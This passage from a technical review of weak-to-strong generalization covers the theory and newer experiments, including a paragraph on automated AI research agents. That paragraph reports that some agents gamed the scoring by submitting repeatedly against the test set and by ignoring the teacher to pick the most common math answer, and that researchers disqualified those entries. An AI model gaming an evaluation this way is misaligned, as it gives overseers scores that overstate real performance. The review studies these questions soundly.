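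## How the result compares with experiments and other theories

Language models are not linear classifiers, so the theorem is relevant to OpenAI's experiments only to the extent that fine-tuning resembles fitting a linear model. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* offers two links between fine-tuning and fitting a linear model.

One is the neural tangent kernel (NTK) approximation. A network's output N(x, θ) depends on the input x and the parameters θ. If fine-tuning moves the parameters only a little from their pretrained values θ₀, then

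N(x, θ) ≈ N(x, θ₀) + (θ − θ₀) · ∇N(x, θ₀)

The vector ∇N(x, θ₀) lists how fast the output changes with each parameter. It depends on the input but stays the same throughout training, so it works as a vector of features, and the parameter changes θ − θ₀ are the weights. A model with billions of parameters has billions of these features but far fewer fine-tuning examples, so it is overparameterized.

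The theory's other link to real networks is the linear probe, a linear classifier trained on a network's internal activations. But the theorem requires more features than pseudolabels, and a layer of a 7-billion-parameter model has only about four thousand activations to use as features, so the theorem applies only to probes trained on fewer pseudolabels than that.

The NTK link is also incomplete. The approximation includes the pretrained model's own output, N(x, θ₀), whereas Wu and Sahai's student starts from zero. It also breaks down when fine-tuning changes the features. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, point out that OpenAI's students did better with full fine-tuning than with linear probes, and analyze a two-layer network that does learn features. Pretraining gives their student an s-dimensional subspace containing the relevant direction,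 which the student then finds from roughly s^(3/2) weakly labeled examples. However, their teacher is already closely aligned with the task, so their theorem doesn't explain how a student could learn from a teacher whose accuracy is near chance.

### Partial gains and imitation

As n grows, the accuracy of Wu and Sahai's teacher tends to 50% and the student's to 100%, so the PGR tends to 1. Results with language models are far less extreme. Wu and Sahai attribute the difference to slow convergence and to true directions that don't line up with the favored ones. Under their one-sparse assumption, a teacher's accuracy also tends to either 50% or 100% unless τ_weak is exactly zero, while real teachers often have accuracies in between.

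The formulas for survival and contamination still allow a rough estimate for such a teacher. The student's ratio of survival to contamination is w₁ times the ratio it would get from the same number of clean labels, and a teacher with accuracy A has w₁ = sin(π(A − 1/2)). If the teacher scores 70% and the ceiling model 90%, the student should score about 84%, a PGR of 0.7. If the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling model 80%, the student should score about 63%, a PGR of 0.14. These accuracies are invented, but they show that the theory can fit both the good recovery on OpenAI's language tasks and the poor recovery on reward modeling, so agreement with any single PGR is weak evidence for the theory.

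The trend with student size is more informative. If the teacher's accuracy stays at 60% and a larger student raises the ceiling from 80% to 95%, the estimated PGR rises from 0.14 to 0.71. This matches OpenAI's language tasks, where larger students tended to recover more of the gap. In chess, PGR fell as the student grew, which this calculation can't reproduce. The most likely explanation seems to be that the student imitates the teacher.

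The theorem has no phase in which the student imitates its teacher, because the teacher's mistakes lie mostly along features that have low variance for the student. Wu and Sahai conjecture that imitation would appear with a third, intermediate level of variance. If most of the teacher's weight lay along a direction that is unfavored in the teacher's features but has intermediate variance in the student's, a student given enough pseudolabels would learn that direction and copy the teacher's mistakes.

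They don't calculate when the student would copy the teacher's mistake, but the earlier formulas suggest an answer. The student's output along the true feature is proportional to w₁ times the favored variance, and its output along the mistaken direction is proportional to the intermediate variance. The student should copy the mistake when the second output is larger and there are enough labels for it to stand out from the noise. If w₁ is 0.16 and the favored variance is 250, the intermediate variance would have to be above about 40. So the student can end up copying the mistake even if it favors the mistaken direction less strongly than the true one. Adding this intermediate level seems more plausible than the two-level version for chess, or for a future model that is very good at predicting human errors.

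### Newer experiments on language models

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to the theorem's setting, in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They used published snapshots of two open models from throughout pretraining, 154 of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. They trained a linear classifier on each frozen snapshot to predict which answers people would find more helpful or less harmful, using labels from smaller models such as Pythia-1B.

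Yao and colleagues, who report accuracy rather than PGR, found that students built on the earliest snapshots (about the first 15 for Pythia) did not outperform the teacher. Accuracy then rose with further pretraining and leveled off. It also correlated with how well a linear probe could detect the relevant concept from the snapshot, with an R² of about 0.90 for Pythia on the harmlessness data. Since only the student's features changed from one snapshot to the next, these results support the theory's emphasis on feature quality. However, they don't test the threshold, and almost any theory based on better features would predict the same trend.

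Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, filtered the weak labels. They trained a small network to judge from the teacher's internal activations whether an answer was right, using a labeled dataset from the same general domain, and kept the answers it rated highest. With a 1-billion-parameter OLMo2 teacher that scored 43.1% on a set of question-answering benchmarks, the 13-billion-parameter student scored

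- 73.8% without fine-tuning
- 74.7% after training on unfiltered weak labels
- 80.9% after training on filtered ones
- 81.2% after training on true labels

Unfiltered labels give a PGR of 0.83 by the usual formula, but the untrained student already has a PGR of 0.81. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead measure recovery from the untrained student, which gives 12% for unfiltered labels and 96% for filtered ones. Unfiltered labels did much better in other pairings, recovering 87% with a Qwen3 student of 14 billion parameters. In the linear model, filtering lowers m in order to raise w₁. The signal-to-noise ratio grows like w₁√m, so discarding half the labels helps if it raises w₁ by more than about 40%.

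AI agents have since searched for better methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues ran nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each in its own sandbox, with a shared forum for findings and a server that returned PGR scores. The main task was to predict which chat response people preferred, with Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the teacher and Qwen3-4B-Base as the student. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

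The 0.97 probably overstates the agents' performance. They could submit as often as they liked for scores on the test set, and some tried to game the setup, for example by ignoring the teacher and choosing the most common answer to a math problem. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) says the researchers detected and disqualified such entries. Transfer to other tasks is better evidence. The best method scored 0.94 on math and 0.47 on coding, where the human baseline was about half as high. A trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system gave no significant improvement.

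None of this tests plain interpolation, because the agents' methods mostly avoid fitting every weak label as given. One method, with a PGR of 0.75, keeps the half of the data whose weak labels best match the student's own representations. Another, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates where the teacher is unreliable and corrects its labels before training. These results do show that a low PGR from plain training is a poor predictor of how much a student could learn from the same teacher.

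### What makes the student better

Theories of weak-to-strong generalization disagree about why the student doesn't inherit all of its teacher's errors. In one group of theories, the student can't fit those errors. Charikar and colleagues (2024), whose work Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) summarize in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, relate the student's gain to its misfit, which is how far it is from matching the teacher. If the student's possible predictors form a convex set that contains the truth, moving from the teacher to the nearest point in that set reduces the distance to the truth. Lang and colleagues (2024) get a similar effect in classification because the student averages out wrong labels over neighborhoods of related inputs.

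Neither argument explains why Wu and Sahai's student outperforms its teacher. The student can represent the teacher exactly, so the nearest point in its set is the teacher itself and the guaranteed gain is zero. The student improves on the teacher because it sees only finitely many labels.

A second explanation is that the student and teacher have different features. Dong and colleagues (2025) show that the student inherits the teacher's random errors along directions the two share and reduces them along others. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the student has a feature equal to the true label, while the teacher's version contains noise independent of all the student's features. If the teacher's squared error is 0.4, the student's falls to 0.16, even though the student fits the teacher's outputs almost perfectly in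 training. The student memorizes the noise through irrelevant features, and its predictions retain 0.6 of the true label.

Wu and Sahai's student gets no such help, since it has every feature the teacher has. The student and teacher differ in the variances of those features, which determine how readily each feature enters the fit. This brings their result close to a third group of theories, based on regularization. Moniri and Hassani (2025) show that a student can compensate for a teacher with too little regularization, and in Medvedev et al. the gain comes from early stopping. In their linear example, gradient descent learns high-variance directions first. If the true signal lies in those directions and the teacher's errors lie in others, a student that stops early enough learns the signal without most of the errors.

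Zeinalpour and Najafi show that a limited number of weak labels can have the same effect without early stopping. Their teacher and student are linear regressions with the same features, both fit exactly to their training data by MNI. The student's weights must lie in the span of its m training inputs, so it cannot fully copy the teacher. Depending on m, this constraint can remove more noise than signal. They contrast their result with Wu and Sahai's, which assumes that the student has stronger features. Their result fits well with the corrected threshold, under which a near-chance model can sometimes improve by training on its own labels.

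According to Wu and Sahai, Somerstep and colleagues (2024) take a transfer-learning view and claim that naive fine-tuning on weak labels tends not to work. Wu and Sahai reply that their theorem gives conditions under which it does. Their reply would be a fair answer to a claim that this fine-tuning never works, but it doesn't rule out that the method usually fails.

### Can a near-chance teacher produce a good student?

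Medvedev et al. appear to directly contradict Wu and Sahai. They prove that, in a broad class of models, a student can't achieve small error if its teacher is only slightly better than chance.

Their proof rests on a property called shrinkage optimality. A predictor has it if multiplying all its outputs by some number between 0 and 1 would not bring them closer, on average over new inputs, to the target it was trained on. Gradient descent from zero on unlimited data has this property whenever it stops, and so do many forms of regularized training. Let L be the squared error, scaled so that always predicting zero gives an error of 1. If the teacher is shrinkage-optimal for the truth and the student is shrinkage-optimal for the teacher, then

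L_student ≥ ¼ (√(1 + 3L_teacher) − √(1 − L_teacher))² ≥ ¾ L_teacher²

A student's error can be no lower than about 0.13 when its teacher's error is 0.4, and no lower than 0.85 when its teacher's error is 0.98. This limit holds for any features, including those learned in pretraining, so giving the student better features can't lower it.

Wu and Sahai's teacher passes on only signs, which are not shrinkage-optimal. A teacher that is right 54% of the time has a squared error of 1.84 if it answers with +1s and −1s, and multiplying its answers by 0.08 would cut that to 0.99. This makes little difference to the comparison, because training on the teacher's numerical outputs instead would change Wu and Sahai's result only by constant factors.

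A companion theorem by Medvedev et al. does apply when the outputs are numerical. It requires a shrinkage-optimal teacher and a student whose outputs are no larger, in mean square, than the teacher's. For large n, Wu and Sahai's model meets the first condition because p_weak exceeds q_weak + r_weak, and the second because q + r exceeds u. The student's squared error must therefore approach 1 as the teacher's does.

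It does approach 1, and the student still becomes almost perfectly accurate. Neither paper makes this comparison, but it follows from the formulas for survival and contamination. Take the student from the earlier example with p = 2, trained on n^1.35 signs, and measure its squared error against the standardized true feature. With the corrected w₁ and all constants set to one:

| Clean labels (n) | Accuracy | Squared error | Squared error after the best rescaling |
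|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 85% | 0.81 | 0.20 |
| 10¹² | 96% | 0.998 | 0.02 |

As n grows, survival goes to zero, so the outputs shrink and the squared error approaches that of a model that always answers zero. Contamination shrinks faster than survival, so the signs become more reliable. Muthukumar and colleagues found the same gap between regression and classification for clean labels. Both theorems are right, and they seem to conflict only because "error" means something different in each. Multiplying the student's outputs by a suitable constant, which a few clean labels could supply, would remove nearly all of the squared error.

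The limit still matters where the size of the output counts and nobody rescales the output. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) shows that the limit is essentially tight in that setting, for wide two-layer networks in which only the top layer learns. When the target is a single spherical harmonic (roughly, a pure frequency on a sphere) and training stops at the right time, the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's. The result assumes that the random features behave like Gaussian ones. When the target mixes several frequencies, the student can fall short of this scaling, because each frequency has a different best stopping time.

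The limit also has exceptions. Medvedev et al. exempt students that start from a pretrained predictor instead of from zero, an exception that covers much ordinary fine-tuning. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, by Diyuan Wu (not David Wu), Chen and colleagues (2026), proves that a well-regularized student can reach the best possible rate of improvement even when its teacher's squared error never falls. The limit presumably doesn't cover such a teacher because the teacher fits too much noise, so shrinking its outputs would help.

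### When more labels or more training hurt

Wu and Sahai's theorem covers only cases where pseudolabels don't outnumber features, and their student always fits its training labels exactly. *From Linear to Nonlinear*, by Oh, Song and Yun, studies a nonlinear student beyond these limits. Each input in their model contains two signals and some noise. Some signals are easy, and others are too hard for the linear teacher, whose labels are no better than chance when an input has only hard signals. When an input has both kinds, the teacher uses the easy signal to label it correctly, and the student can use that label to learn the hard signal as well.

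When data are scarce, the student fits all the weak labels, and the thresholds for benign and harmful overfitting differ only by a constant factor. In a simulation with a teacher that was 85% accurate, a student trained on 75 weak labels reached about the same accuracy, and one trained on 2,000 did better.

With 20,000 labels, the student instead became almost perfect on new data early in training, while still disagreeing with the teacher's wrong labels. As training continued, it fitted those labels too and lost accuracy. Oh and colleagues prove the early gain but only observe the later loss. Their explanation for the loss is that the student soon fits the correct labels, so the wrong ones dominate later updates and undo what it learned about the hard signals.

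They saw a milder version on modified images of handwritten digits. The student was about 1.4 points worse than its teacher with 500 weak labels, about 2 points better with 1,500, and less than 1 point better with 2,500, although the results varied by several points between runs. Zeinalpour and Najafi report that Busbridge and colleagues (2025) found the same decline in language models, where the student's advantage over its teacher shrank toward zero beyond some number of teacher-labeled examples, even when the student was much larger.
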